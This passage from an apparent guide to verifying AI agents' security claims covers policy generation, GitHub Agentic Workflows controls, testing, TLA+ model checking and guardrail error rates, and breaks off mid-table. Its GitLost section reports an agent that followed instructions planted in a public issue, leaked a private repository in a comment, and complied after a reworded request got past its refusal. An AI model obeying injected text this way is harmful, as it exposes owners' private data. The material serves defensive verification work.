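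The tool also generated tests, in which the policies refused 98.9% of the requests they should refuse and allowed 82.2% of those they should allow. The policies refuse everything by default, which makes the first figure less impressive, since a policy that never allowed anything would pass every refusal test. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy attribute most of the wrongful refusals to badly generated tests. They also acknowledge a deeper weakness, that the policy and its tests come from the same reading of the sentence. If the model misreads "nurses" as "all staff", the policy will be wrong and the tests may well pass. They plan to generate the tests separately.

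AutoCedar goes further towards proof. The system, from Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AutoCedar*, writes policies in Cedar, a language designed so that software can compare two policies across every possible request. A reviewer, who may be a person or another model, first approves small pieces of the intended meaning one at a time. From these, AutoCedar calculates two boundaries for each kind of action: a floor F, the requests that the policy must allow, and a ceiling C, the requests that it may allow. A model then writes the policy, and a verifier checks that the set P of permitted requests satisfies

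F ⊆ P ⊆ C.

If the check fails, the verifier can supply a specific request that the policy handles wrongly, and the model tries again. The boundaries stay fixed, so the model cannot pass the check by changing them.

AutoCedar produced a policy equivalent to an independently prepared correct one in 178 of 200 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. A second test used 316 requests drawn from requirements in healthcare, education and conference management. AutoCedar's vocabulary could not express 46 of them, and its policies decided 268 of the remaining 270 correctly.

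The check also cannot detect a misunderstanding that existed before it began. Vatsa and colleagues give the example of a musician who lets band members download her new album. If the vocabulary records only that a user is a "band member", members of every band can download it. The policy would still pass verification because the boundaries contain the same error. Only a reviewer who notices the problem in the vocabulary can prevent this. AutoCedar also does not check actions that the written requirements never mention.

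A project that uses such a tool should therefore publish the generated rule beside the original sentence. The software applies the rule rather than the sentence, and a reader who compares the two may catch a misreading that every automatic test missed.

### Rewriting the bot's third claim

The invented bot's third claim, "it never reveals confidential information", has the same problem as "never commit secrets". It depends on the meaning of what the bot writes, so a permission rule can't enforce it. The project can put the sentence in the system prompt as an instruction, but the claim would then depend on the model following it.

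To make the claim enforceable, the maintainers can ask what the bot must do before it can reveal a secret. Often it must first open a file that contains one and then send the contents somewhere. Software can check both actions before they happen. The new claim is: "The bot cannot read these files or contact unlisted hosts." It comes with a list of the files and a list of the hosts (network addresses) that the bot may connect to.

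Each half needs a control that covers every route. If the bot ran on Claude Code, a deny rule could stop its file-reading tool from opening a listed file, but a program started from the command line might still open it, so the project would also need the filesystem sandbox. For the network half, Yan found when auditing the study's own table of controls that a list of allowed domains in Claude Code blocks nothing by itself. The sandbox refuses other hosts only if the developer also turns on `strictAllowlist` or a lockdown managed by the organisation. A project that published only its list of hosts could make the new claim in good faith and still be wrong. These settings are only part of a complete permission setup, but they show what a verifier should look for.

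The new claim is much easier to refute. A tester can tell the bot to open a listed file or connect to an unlisted host, and a single success proves the claim false. In AutoCedar's terms, the claim sets a ceiling on what the bot can do, and the project also needs a floor. The maintainers should therefore test that the bot can still do its job, since a bot that can read no files and contact no hosts would also satisfy the claim.

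The rewriting gives up a good deal of what the old claim promised:

| Confidential material | Does the new claim protect it? |
|---|---|
| An access key in a listed file | Yes, as long as no copy exists elsewhere. |
| A key in a file that someone adds next month | Only after someone adds the file to the list. |
| A password that a user pastes into an issue | No. The bot has to read issues, and may repeat the password in its answer. |
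| A secret in the bot's own prompt | No. The model has the text without opening any file. |
| A security flaw that the maintainers have not announced | Only in part. The bot may work it out from the public code. |

The host list does not help with the last three, because it has to include the site that hosts the repository, where the bot posts its answers. Anything the bot has access to can therefore reach the public through a permitted connection. Checking replies against a stored list of keys, as suggested earlier, would catch exact copies of those keys, but not a key with a space inserted or a paraphrased description of a flaw.

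Users may care most about the part that was removed from the claim. The old claim covered people who accidentally include private data in a bug report, although nothing enforced it. The new claim does not cover them, and the front page should say so in a sentence next to it. The maintainers can keep the old wording in the system prompt, where it probably helps, and list it publicly as an instruction to the bot.

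## Reading a published configuration

The invented bot's first claim is that it can change the repository only through declared operations. A verifier can check much of this by reading files if the platform that runs the bot keeps its controls in files, as GitHub Agentic Workflows does. It runs AI agents inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for starting automated jobs when something happens in a repository. The agents typically sort new issues, investigate failed tests and update documentation. GitHub (2026) announced a public preview on 11 June 2026. Rojas (2026) reports in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* that the general release followed on 28 October and covers every repository on github.com, including those on the free plan.

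### From Markdown to lock file

A maintainer writes a workflow as a Markdown file, plain text with simple formatting marks. The file opens with a block of settings, the frontmatter, and continues with instructions to the agent in ordinary English. A compiler turns it into a much longer file ending in `.lock.yml`, written in YAML, the settings format that GitHub Actions reads. GitHub Actions runs this lock file, as IT Brief New Zealand points out, although the agent's instructions are in the Markdown file.

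According to GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the compiler rejects invalid settings and any expression outside an approved list. It pins each reusable component to a hash that identifies the exact code, so nobody can swap in a different version under the same name. In strict mode, the default, it also refuses to compile a workflow that gives the agent write permissions, leaves the network settings unstated or allows hosts by wildcard. It then divides the workflow into jobs, each with its own permissions.

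The lock file therefore contains settings that the Markdown does not. Some come from imported files, the compiler adds others by default, and each job's permissions appear only after the compiler has divided the workflow into jobs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, tells anyone checking by hand to inspect the agent job's permissions in the lock file.

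The two files can also stop matching if a maintainer edits the Markdown without recompiling it or changes the lock file by hand. To detect tampering, the compiler stores a hash of the frontmatter, and the workflow checks it before the agent starts. This should catch settings that have changed since compilation, but it may miss a hand edit further down the lock file. A verifier can find such edits by compiling the Markdown with the same compiler version and comparing the result with the published lock file. Neither check helps against someone who can change both files. For that case, GitHub recommends branch protection, code review and signed commits.

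### The controls

In most automated jobs on GitHub Actions, any process on the machine can read passwords stored in environment variables and contact any host. This is convenient for ordinary scripts but dangerous for an agent that reads strangers' text, because that text can cause the agent to follow a stranger's instructions, which is called prompt injection. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that the designers of Agentic Workflows assumed the agent would try to read and write things it shouldn't, and would abuse the channels it legitimately has.

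The agent's own job has read-only permissions. The specification writes the rule as

permissions(agent) ∩ {issues: write, pull-requests: write, contents: write, …} = ∅,

meaning that the agent's permissions include none that allow writing. GitHub's project has a script that checks workflow files for this.

The agent runs in a container, an isolated environment with a restricted view of the machine. Coding agents need the compilers and other programs installed on the machine, so GitHub lets them use much of the filesystem but makes most of it read-only and hides some paths. A firewall sends the agent's web traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains.

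The agent needs keys to use a model and to fetch data from GitHub, but it never holds them. A proxy in a separate container adds the model key to each request. A gateway in another container holds the keys for the agent's tools, which the agent reaches through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools). A hijacked agent therefore can't copy a key and post it, but it can still use whatever access the key gives, because the gateway will make calls for it. GitHub similarly warns that the model proxy doesn't protect against other code running in the agent's container.

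"Safe outputs" handle everything the agent wants to write. The agent can only put requests on a list, such as a request to post a comment with a certain text. After it finishes, a separate job downloads the list and processes it in a fixed order:

1. It checks that each request has the right format.
2. It counts the requests of each type. If there are more than the maximum, it rejects the whole batch and not only the surplus.
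3. It cleans the text of dangerous content and removes links to unlisted sites.
4. It checks the target repository. Without a list of permitted repositories, requests can affect only the one where the workflow runs.
5. It resolves references to other items, such as an issue that an earlier request will create.
6. It carries out the requests that remain.

GitHub's example sets a maximum of three pull requests per run, the same limit as in the bot's second claim. Before any of this, a second AI model checks the requests for leaked secrets, malicious code and policy violations, and can stop the run. That check depends on a model's judgement, whereas the others follow fixed rules.

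All of this is GitHub's description of its own design. The specification sets out what a conforming system must do, and a verifier should not read it as a test report.

### What the logs record

The workflow keeps a log at each boundary and saves several files from the run:

| Source | What it records |
|---|---|
| Firewall | The agent's network requests and their destinations |
| Model proxy | Metadata about requests to the model and its responses |
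| Tool gateway and MCP servers | The agent's tool calls |
| Agent container | Sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables |
| Saved files | The full prompt, the operations the agent requested and its proposed code changes |

Anyone can read the logs of a public project, which helps a verifier check claim 1. The specification requires everything the workflow creates to link to the run that created it, so the verifier can start from one of the bot's comments, open the run and look for the matching request. If the bot's account has made a change with no such link, the verifier should ask the maintainers where it came from.

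Public logs can also leak private data, a risk the specification lists. Before saving files, the workflow searches them for the exact values of registered secrets and masks all but the first three characters. It does not detect confidential documents or unregistered keys. The invented project planned to publish its logs but withhold the text of blocked replies. On this platform, the saved files include the agent's requested operations, so the maintainers would first have to find out who can download those files.

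### Checking claim 1

Suppose the invented project runs its bot with the following workflow, a simplified one in the style of the samples on GitHub's project site.

```
---
on:
  issues:
    types: [opened]
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
tools:
  github:
    github-token: ${{ secrets.GITHUB_TOKEN }}
network:
  allowed:
    - defaults
safe-outputs:
  add-comment:
    max: 1
  create-pull-request:
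    max: 3
---
Answer the new issue. If the fix is small, propose it
in a pull request. Never reveal confidential information.
```

The `github-token` line names the credential that the agent's GitHub tools use. GitHub Actions creates `GITHUB_TOKEN` automatically for each run, and it gives access only to the repository where the workflow runs. The two `permissions` lines limit this token to reading files and issues, but they don't affect any other token. If a maintainer replaced the automatic token with one created by hand, the `permissions` lines would look the same, but a reader couldn't tell from them what the new token allowed.

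With the automatic token, the agent can read the repository's files and issues. Since the repository is public, so can everyone else.

The maintainers declare two write operations, commenting and opening pull requests, under `safe-outputs`. GitHub's documentation shows that, in the lock file, the commenting job needs permission to write to issues. The pull request job needs permission to write to both pull requests and the repository's contents, because a pull request needs a branch to hold the proposed code. Write access to the contents would also let a program push code directly, so Claim 1 depends on GitHub's code for that job as well as on the permissions. A verifier should also confirm that no other job in the lock file can write to the repository.

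The `network` line allows only `defaults`, a bundle of basic infrastructure hosts such as those used to check certificates. The bundle's contents are defined outside the workflow, so the verifier has to look them up. For claim 1, the host list is a backup safeguard, because an agent that found a working key, such as one a user had pasted into an issue, could use it only at a host it could reach.

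This workflow has no custom steps or jobs, and a verifier should check that the lock file has none either. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the protections do not cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. Suppose the maintainers add a job that rebuilds the documentation after each run and commits the result, which requires write permission. If the job uses a build script that the agent has just edited, the agent can change the repository through an undeclared route. Claim 1 would then be false, even though every line shown above would be the same.

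As written, the workflow supports claim 1 if GitHub's components work as documented. The verifier also has to read the repository's other workflows, because the bot may run in more than one, and must rely on the maintainers' statement that the bot holds no keys elsewhere. The last sentence of the prose is an instruction, so it adds nothing to claim 1 and gives claim 3 only weak support.

On public repositories, GitHub by default hides material from the agent's tools unless it comes from an owner, member or collaborator. A bot that answers public issues must have access to what the public writes, so its maintainers have to relax this filter or put the issue's text directly into the prompt. If they put it in the prompt, the workflow first cleans the text, for example by disabling mentions of other users and removing links to untrusted sites. This cleaning does not remove hostile requests written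 in plain English.

### GitLost

In July 2026, the company Noma Security showed what such a request could do. Levi, in *GitLost*, names the attack and lists four features of the vulnerable workflow:

- It started when someone assigned an issue.
- It read the issue's title and body.
- It could post a comment in response.
- It had read access to other repositories in the organisation, both public and private.

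The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, written to look like a routine request from a sales executive but containing instructions for the agent. When an automation assigned the issue, the agent fetched the README (introductory) files of a public and a private repository and posted their contents in a public comment. An outsider could have done the same without credentials, because the attack required only opening an issue.

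Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that the researchers attacked only their own repositories. The demonstration shows that the leak was possible, but not that anyone had used it against a real organisation, or how many organisations had a similar workflow. Expert Insights also reports that the model refused the request but complied after the researchers reworded it.

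Information about GitHub's response comes mostly from second-hand reports. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) confirms that GitHub knew of the finding before publication. Noma had suggested that GitHub add a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported that GitHub had not added the note and had not answered questions from the news site The Register. A later newsletter, Kiteworks' *GitHub's AI Agent Leaked Private Code With One Word*, states that GitHub then updated its documentation and that Noma considers the underlying design flaw still present.

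Commentators disagreed about whether this was a flaw in GitHub's product or a mistake in one workflow. Noma called it a critical vulnerability, as did SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. Expert Insights called the workflow misconfigured and blamed excessive permissions and a guardrail that the attackers could bypass with the right wording. Wing Security argued that nobody had exploited a software vulnerability, since the attacker had only prompted an agent to use permissions it already had.

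The argument for calling the leak a misconfiguration is that GitHub did not choose to give a bot that reads strangers' messages access to private repositories. Noma's explanation partly supports this. In SC Media's *'GitLost' prompt injection leaks private repos via GitHub Agentic Workflows*, Levi attributes the danger to a mismatch between where the agent's permissions lie and where its inputs come from. But GitHub presents its product as secure against prompt injection, and the compiler already refuses other risky settings, so a team could reasonably have expected at least a warning about this one.

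A software patch would not settle the matter, because ordinary language has no firm boundary between data and instructions. Noma compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack in which a website runs a visitor's input as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by keeping input separate from commands. But a commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) points out that users of these agents intend their input as instructions. Both sides of the dispute recommend much the same remedy, limiting what the agent can reach.

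### The line that gives it away

The invented bot's workflow becomes vulnerable to the same kind of leak if the maintainers change one line:

```
    github-token: ${{ secrets.ORG_READ_TOKEN }}
```

Suppose this token gives read access to every repository in the organisation. The maintainers may have a good reason for this, such as letting the bot consult internal notes when it answers a question. A verifier who sees any token other than the automatic one should ask which repositories it covers. The configuration does not show this, because the line contains only the token's name, and outsiders cannot see the GitHub settings that define its permissions. The project therefore needs the list of keys and permissions that it planned to publish, although readers have to take that list on trust.

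mcp.directory's *GitLost* shows compiled configuration from Noma's demonstration in which a read-only flag appears beside the token variable. The flag can mislead a reader because it prevents the tools from changing anything but does not limit how many repositories they can read.

Claim 1 is still true with the new token. If a stranger's issue led the bot to publish the internal notes, the bot would do so in a comment, which is a declared operation. Claim 3 would then be false, but the narrower claim that replaced it, about listed files and unlisted hosts, would still be true unless someone had put the internal notes on the list.

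Assuming that a workflow like Noma's has all the standard controls switched on, each can do its job during the leak:

| Control | What it achieves | Why the text still gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only permissions | The agent changes nothing in the private repository. | It only has to read the file. |
| Container | The agent does not escape onto the host machine. | It gets the file through a permitted tool. |
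| Network allowlist | The agent contacts no unlisted host. | The comment appears on GitHub itself. |
| Credentials kept from the agent | The agent never sees the token. | The gateway uses the token for it. |
| Safe outputs | The workflow posts one comment, within the limit. | The fixed checks do not ask where the text came from. |

According to GitHub's documentation, the layer containing safe outputs does not protect against wrongly assigned permissions in the configuration. The second model might detect private text in a comment, but a verifier cannot assume that it would.

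To close the gap, a control has to consider reading and writing together. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes one from GitHub's research group. It gives the agent and each resource a set of secrecy labels S, for how confidential they are, and a set of integrity labels I, for how far to trust them. The agent may write to a resource only if

S(agent) ⊆ S(resource) and I(resource) ⊆ I(agent).

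If the agent carries a secrecy label for a private repository, it can write only to places that carry the same label. Public comments do not carry it, so the system refuses to post them. The drawback is that an agent handling private notes cannot answer in public even when the answer contains nothing confidential. The second condition stops an agent with low integrity from writing to a resource that needs high integrity.

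Under GitHub's October specification, "private workflows" cannot send data to public places by default, and strict mode will not compile a workflow that opts out. The wording does not make clear whether this rule covers a workflow in a public repository that holds a token for private repositories, as in Noma's setup. Maintainers with that setup should test the rule with a harmless private file before relying on it.

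Levi told SC Media that the leak needs broad access, an open input channel and a built-in way to publish, so removing any one of them would stop it. The invented bot has to read strangers' issues and answer them in public, so its maintainers can remove only the broad access, which they would do by going back to the automatic token.

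## Testing controls that follow fixed rules

The invented bot's second claim is that it opens at most three pull requests per run. A reader can find the number three in the published configuration, but that doesn't show that the software stops there. Tests can show more. The limit is a fixed rule, so one run with four pull requests refutes the claim. (A filter that is itself a model will get some items wrong, so its tests have to estimate error rates instead.)

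GitHub's specification for Agentic Workflows describes two ways to check limits on the number of requests. A script examines the code for each type of operation to see whether it compares the number of requests with the maximum. Integration tests submit too many requests and check whether the software rejects them. The tests are stronger evidence, because a program could make the comparison and then ignore the result.

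### Three tests for claim 2

Suppose the project runs the bot on its own server. A small program there handles each request as it arrives, whereas GitHub's platform evaluates the whole batch at the end. The program keeps a record for each run in a file that survives a crash.

```
open_pull_request(run, request):
  1  if request.id is in the run's record: return the earlier result
  2  if the record has 3 or more entries: refuse
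  3  create the pull request
  4  add request.id to the record
```

The maintainers write three tests:

```
third allowed:    send requests A, B, C
                  expect pull requests A, B, C
fourth refused:   send requests A, B, C, D
                  expect pull requests A, B, C and a refusal for D
retry:            send requests A, B, B again, C
                  expect pull requests A, B, C
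```

The tests send requests straight to the program, without the AI model. If a tester asked the model to open four pull requests and it opened only two, the test would pass without reaching the limit. The tests also check which pull requests exist in a practice repository, because the bot's record may be wrong.

The retry test covers a common network fault in which GitHub creates a pull request but the reply gets lost, so the bot sends the request again. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a system that checks an agent's tool calls against written policies, can enforce a similar rule, which lets the agent make a change at most once, even if it retries after an uncertain response.

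The pseudocode still has a fault that these tests miss. If the program crashes between lines 3 and 4, the pull request exists but the record doesn't include it. A retry then opens a duplicate, and the run can end with four pull requests. The maintainers can fix this by swapping the two lines. After a crash, the bot may then open one fewer than the three pull requests it is allowed, but it can't open a fourth. They also need a test that stops the program between the two lines and restarts it.

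### Deleting the check

A negative test is a test run on a deliberately broken version of the program. If the test can detect the fault, it must fail. The maintainers break the program in three ways, one at a time, and run the same tests each time.

| Version | Third allowed | Fourth refused | Retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | pass | pass | pass |
| Line 2 deleted (no limit) | pass | **fail** | pass |
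| Line 1 deleted (no duplicate check) | pass | pass | **fail** |
| Limit set to 2 | **fail** | **fail** | **fail** |

The "third allowed" test passes whether or not there is a limit, so it is not evidence for claim 2. If the project published only this test, readers could not tell a bot with the limit from one that could open fifty pull requests. The test is still worth keeping because it catches a limit that is too strict.

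Without the duplicate check, the retry test creates pull requests A, B and a second B, and the program rejects C. A test that only counted pull requests would still pass because there are three, but the retry test fails because it checks which ones exist.

A broken version also has to fail for the right reason. If deleting a line stops the program from starting, every test fails and the maintainers learn nothing about the limit. A useful failure produces a message such as "expected 3 pull requests, found 4".

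Programmers can automate this with mutation testing, in which a tool makes many small changes to a program and runs the tests after each one. Each changed version is usually called a mutant, which is "killed" if at least one test fails and "survives" otherwise (*Hybrid Fault-Driven Mutation Testing for Python*, 2026). Typical changes include deleting a statement, altering a constant or replacing one comparison with another. In the bot's program, changing "3 or more" to "more than 3" would let a fourth pull request through, so the "fourth refused" test would fail and kill that mutant.

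Many projects publish a coverage figure, the share of their code that runs during testing. Coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests would detect a fault (*Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, 2026). "Third allowed" runs line 2 three times, so a coverage report would mark the limit as tested.

Hill (2026), in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, tested a program he had written to check bundles of evidence for claims about AI agents. The program had 112 places where it could refuse a bundle. Hill disabled them one at a time, and in 75 cases no test failed. He had also prepared sixteen falsified bundles to prove that the program could refuse, but on their own these detected only 10 of the 112 disabled refusals.

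Hill then fixed four known defects and wrote tests for the fixes, but the share of deletions detected barely changed, from 37 of 112 to 39 of 119, with no gain among the original 112. Writing a test for each refusal whose deletion had gone undetected raised the figure to 112 of 119. Some of that gain was inevitable because the new tests targeted exactly what the score measures. The study also covers only one program, measured by its author. Still, it suggests that a project that adds tests only after bug reports may leave most of its refusals untested.

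Hill's measuring tools also reported success seven times without measuring anything. In separate work, he had used a script that searched the test output for the word "Tests", which appears whether the tests pass or fail. A maintainer should run the whole test command on a broken version at least once and check that the command itself reports a failure.

### Two processes at once

The three tests send their requests one after another. Suppose a single run of the bot prepares fixes in two parallel processes, P and Q, and two pull requests are already open.

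| Step | Process P | Process Q | Pull requests open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the record, finds 2 entries | | 2 |
| 2 | | Reads the record, finds 2 entries | 2 |
| 3 | Opens a pull request | | 3 |
| 4 | | Opens a pull request | 4 |

Each process read a record of two pull requests, one below the limit, and opened another. If the program stored a number instead of a list, each process would add one to the two it had read and write three. The bot's log would then show three pull requests while the repository had four.

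Each process checks the limit and then creates a pull request, and the computer can interleave the two processes' steps in six orders. In four of them, both checks happen before either creation, and the run ends with four pull requests. In the other two, one process finishes before the other checks, so the limit holds. The gap between a check and a creation may last only milliseconds, so a tester could start two processes hundreds of times without hitting an order that breaks the limit.

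To remove the fault, the maintainers put a lock around the steps that check and update the record, so that Q can't read the record until P has updated it. To test the lock, they can make the program pause P just after its check, start Q, wait briefly and then release P. The test must end with three pull requests if the lock is in place and four if it has been deleted.

GitHub's platform avoids this race because it counts the requests only after the agent has finished.

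### Model checking

The number of possible orders grows quickly. Five processes with two steps each can interleave in 113,400 ways, far too many to write a test for each. Model checking searches these orders systematically. Here, "model" means a small formal description of a mechanism, not an AI model.

TLA+ is a common language for such descriptions and has a model checker called TLC. *AgentRFC* (2026), which uses both to examine the protocols that AI agents communicate through, lists the parts of a TLA+ description: a starting state, the steps that can lead from one state to the next, and invariants, which are conditions that must hold in every reachable state. TLC explores all the reachable states of a finite version of the description. If a state breaks an invariant, TLC produces a counterexample, which is a minimal sequence of steps from the starting state to that state.

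A description of the bot's faulty program fits in a few lines:

```
state:      opened (a number), and a stage for each of P and Q
start:      opened = 2, both processes waiting
check:      a waiting process becomes cleared if opened < 3,
            otherwise it finishes
create:     a cleared process finishes, and opened goes up by 1
invariant:  opened ≤ 3
```

This model has ten reachable states, few enough to list by hand. In one of them, both processes have finished and `opened` is 4. The table above shows the shortest sequence that leads to that state. If the maintainers merge "check" and "create" into one step, which is in effect what the lock does, only four states remain and `opened` never exceeds 3.

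The result applies only to the model, which has two processes and no crashes, so TLC can't find the crash fault described earlier. The maintainers can add a crash step and more processes, but each search still covers a finite case. A result for any number of processes requires a mathematical proof. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), AI agents try to write such proofs. They use TLC to test their ideas quickly, but a separate proof checker, TLAPS, has to accept the final proof.

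### OpenClaw's models

OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that people can reach through messaging services, has described TLA+ models of its own safeguards. OpenClaw's *Formal verification (security models)* lists claims with a command to check each one. Many have a paired negative model, which contains a realistic fault and must produce a counterexample. The main claims include these:

| Subject | Claim | Must pass | Must produce a counterexample |
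|---|---|---|---|
| Tool execution approval | A connected device runs a command only if the command is declared and on an allowlist, and after live approval where the owner requires it. Nobody can reuse an approval. | `nodes-pipeline`, `approvals-token` | `nodes-pipeline-negative`, `approvals-token-negative` |
| Session isolation | Private messages from different people stay in separate sessions unless the owner links or configures them otherwise. | `routing-isolation` | `routing-isolation-negative` |
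| Pairing limits | Requests to pair with the agent expire, and only a set number can wait at once. | `pairing`, `pairing-cap` | `pairing-negative`, `pairing-cap-negative` |
| Gateway exposure | If the owner opens the agent's gateway to other machines, a token or password blocks attackers who lack it. | `gateway-exposure-v2`, `gateway-exposure-v2-protected` | `gateway-exposure-v2-negative` |

Another pair covers the same fault as the bot's parallel processes. In `pairing-race`, the check on the number of waiting requests is locked, and the cap must hold. In `pairing-race-negative`, checking and writing are separate steps, and TLC must find a case where the number of waiting requests exceeds the cap.

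Under OpenClaw's earlier instructions, readers ran a model by downloading a separate repository, installing Java 11 or later and typing `make` followed by the name in the table. The repository included a fixed version of the TLA+ tools, so every reader used the same one. By July 2026, OpenClaw was warning that GitHub returned "Repository not found". On the current page, OpenClaw describes the instructions as unavailable and advises readers to ask the maintainers for the repository's new location. Readers could also try clawdbot-formal-models, the repository name that OpenClaw's *Fix repository links in formal-verification.md (#10200)* once put in the links.

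Outsiders can't confirm any row of the table until the models are public again. Meanwhile, the project's wording has become more confident. The project used to call a machine-checked argument for its security policy a goal, and it now says the models provide one for each path they cover.

OpenClaw has also changed one claim. In July, it described private-message sessions as isolated by default. It now describes one owner's private messages as sharing a session by default, and it expects people who run inboxes for several users to choose a stricter setting. The commands beside the claim haven't changed, so a reader can't tell whether anyone updated the models to match.

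OpenClaw warns that the models are not the full TypeScript program, that the two can diverge, and that results hold only for the states TLC explores. Some claims also assume that the owner has deployed and configured the agent correctly.

OpenClaw has no public automated runs of the models "yet", according to its documentation, and a list of its automated jobs from July 2026 includes no model checking. But the project once had a workflow that ran models on every pull request. The maintainers deleted it in *CI: remove formal models conformance workflow*, though an unofficial mirror of the code preserves the file.

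Even that workflow would have been weak evidence:

- It looked for drift only by extracting certain constants from the code and comparing them with the models' copies. A change in the approval logic could have gone unnoticed.
- If it found drift, it posted a comment marked "informational", which did not block the change.
- It ran the negative models under a setting that ignores failures and had no step to confirm that each one produced a counterexample. If a broken model had started to pass, the workflow would have finished as usual.
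- It left out the `pairing-race` pair.

`queue-drain` was on both the list of negative models and the list of models that must pass. Nothing in the workflow would have reported this contradiction.

### Keeping a model and the code in step

Other projects have found better ways to compare a model with the program it describes. One is to generate sequences of steps from the model and replay them in the program. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that this exposed several mismatches, including wrong conditions and wrong variable assignments. But the method can miss program behavior that the model leaves out. *AgentRFC* replays TLC's counterexamples against a live implementation to check whether a fault in the model also exists there.

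Trace validation starts with the program instead. The program records what it does, and TLC checks whether the model allows that sequence. The bot could log each check and creation during its concurrency test. If both checks appeared in the log before either creation, the model with the lock would not allow that sequence, and the maintainers would know that the lock was missing or broken.

The method has helped find serious safety violations in the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), open-source software for services that several organisations share. *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications* (2024) describes how engineers used traces from CCF's existing tests to correct a model of its consensus algorithm. Model checking then revealed the violations, which the engineers fixed in the code. CCF now validates traces as part of its automated tests. Introducing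 the method took considerable work. *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024) reports 88 small commits to the trace description and 107 changes to the consensus model.

A model can match a trace and still be too permissive. If a model of the bot allowed any number of pull requests, every log would match it, including one with four. *Specula* (2026) automatically repairs models that fail to match the code, then checks each repaired model against its invariants again to guard against repairs that simply make the model more permissive.

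*LEANGUARD* uses policies written as programs in Lean, a language that can also express mathematical proofs. This avoids part of the problem because the proofs cover the rules that actually run, rather than a separate model of them. The result still depends on the record of earlier events that the rules use.

A forced concurrency test and a ten-state model are probably enough for a counter as simple as the bot's. The maintainers should keep the model in the same repository as the code, so that one pull request can change both and neither gets lost separately.

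### What to publish beside a test

A green badge on the project's front page gives a reader very little information. *Ethical Hyper-Velocity (EHV)* (2026), which proposes a system for enforcing rules on AI agents, describes its model check in more useful detail. It names the TLC version and the bounds (three actions and a maximum policy version of 5), reports 324 distinct states, and supplies the model and the output log. A reader can see that the search was small and judge the result accordingly.

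Hill ties every count to a particular commit, after an early draft of his paper went out of date by citing line numbers in a live repository. For claim 2, the invented project could publish the following:

| Item | What to publish for claim 2 |
|---|---|
| Command | One command that runs the tests and the model check, and another that deletes the limit, the duplicate check and the lock in turn. The second reports success only if the expected test fails each time. |
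| Version | The commit that contains the code, tests and model, with the versions of the test tools and TLC. |
| Run log | The full output of a public automated run, with its date. It includes the failures of the broken versions, the bounds of the model and the number of states. |
| Cases not covered | More than two processes in one run; a crash while two processes are active; pull requests opened with a different credential; a server that runs other code than the tested commit. |

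The maintainers may find the last row uncomfortable to write, but it helps a verifier most. Someone who wants to refute claim 2 can start by trying a third process or looking for a second credential, without first repeating the tests that already pass.

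## Measuring guardrails that are themselves models

The invented bot's fourth claim, that a content filter screens every reply, needs a different kind of test from the pull request limit if the filter is itself an AI model. Such a filter has learned from examples what harmful text looks like, and it can stop ten harmful replies and miss the eleventh without being broken. The maintainers can only estimate how often it errs on a particular kind of text. They have to count both the harmful replies it misses and the harmless ones it blocks.

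### Recall, false positives and precision

Testers run the filter on items whose correct labels they already know, and calculate three rates from the results:

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually harmful.

Suppose the project uses Llama Guard 3. In the test by Jin and colleagues described earlier, its recall on the ToxicChat dataset was 0.54. It correctly passed 0.89 of the safe items, so its false positive rate was 0.11. If 100 of the bot's next 10,000 replies are unsafe, then at those rates the filter catches 54 of them and misses 46. It also flags 1,089 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so only 54 of its 1,143 flags, or 4.7%, are correct.

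The 1% share of unsafe replies is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If u is the unsafe share, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = r·u / (r·u + f·(1 − u)).

The same filter gives very different results on 10,000 replies as u changes:

| Unsafe share | Caught | Missed | Harmless replies flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23% | 1,242 | 1,058 | 847 | 59% |
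| 10% | 540 | 460 | 990 | 35% |
| 1% | 54 | 46 | 1,089 | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 5 | 1,099 | 0.5% |

The first row matches the 59% precision that Jin and colleagues reported, which implies that about 23% of their test items were unsafe. The share is probably far lower among a bot's replies to bug reports. The project would have to label a random sample of those replies to find which row of the table applies.

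If 1% of replies are unsafe, a bot that withholds every reply Llama Guard 3 flags will leave about one harmless issue in nine unanswered. If a maintainer reads the flagged replies instead, they will read about 21 for each harmful one they find. Filtering lowers the unsafe share of the replies that get through from 1% to about 0.5%. Accuracy alone would hide this benefit, because Llama Guard 3 would classify about 88.7% of these replies correctly, while a filter that approved everything would classify about 99% correctly.

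Many filters give each message a score and flag it if the score exceeds a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones. A recall figure therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

### What a clean test run shows

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. Suppose the maintainers give the bot a made-up access key, hold 300 test conversations with it, and never see the key in a reply. If the bot leaks the key with probability p in each conversation, the probability of 300 clean conversations is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. To find the largest p that is reasonably compatible with the result, statisticians usually ask when this probability falls to 5%. For n conversations,

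(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a guardrail has no leaks in 300 trials, the 95% upper bound on its leak rate is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than that, 300 trials without a leak would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate may be much lower, or zero.

| Clean conversations | 95% upper bound on the leak rate |
|---|---|
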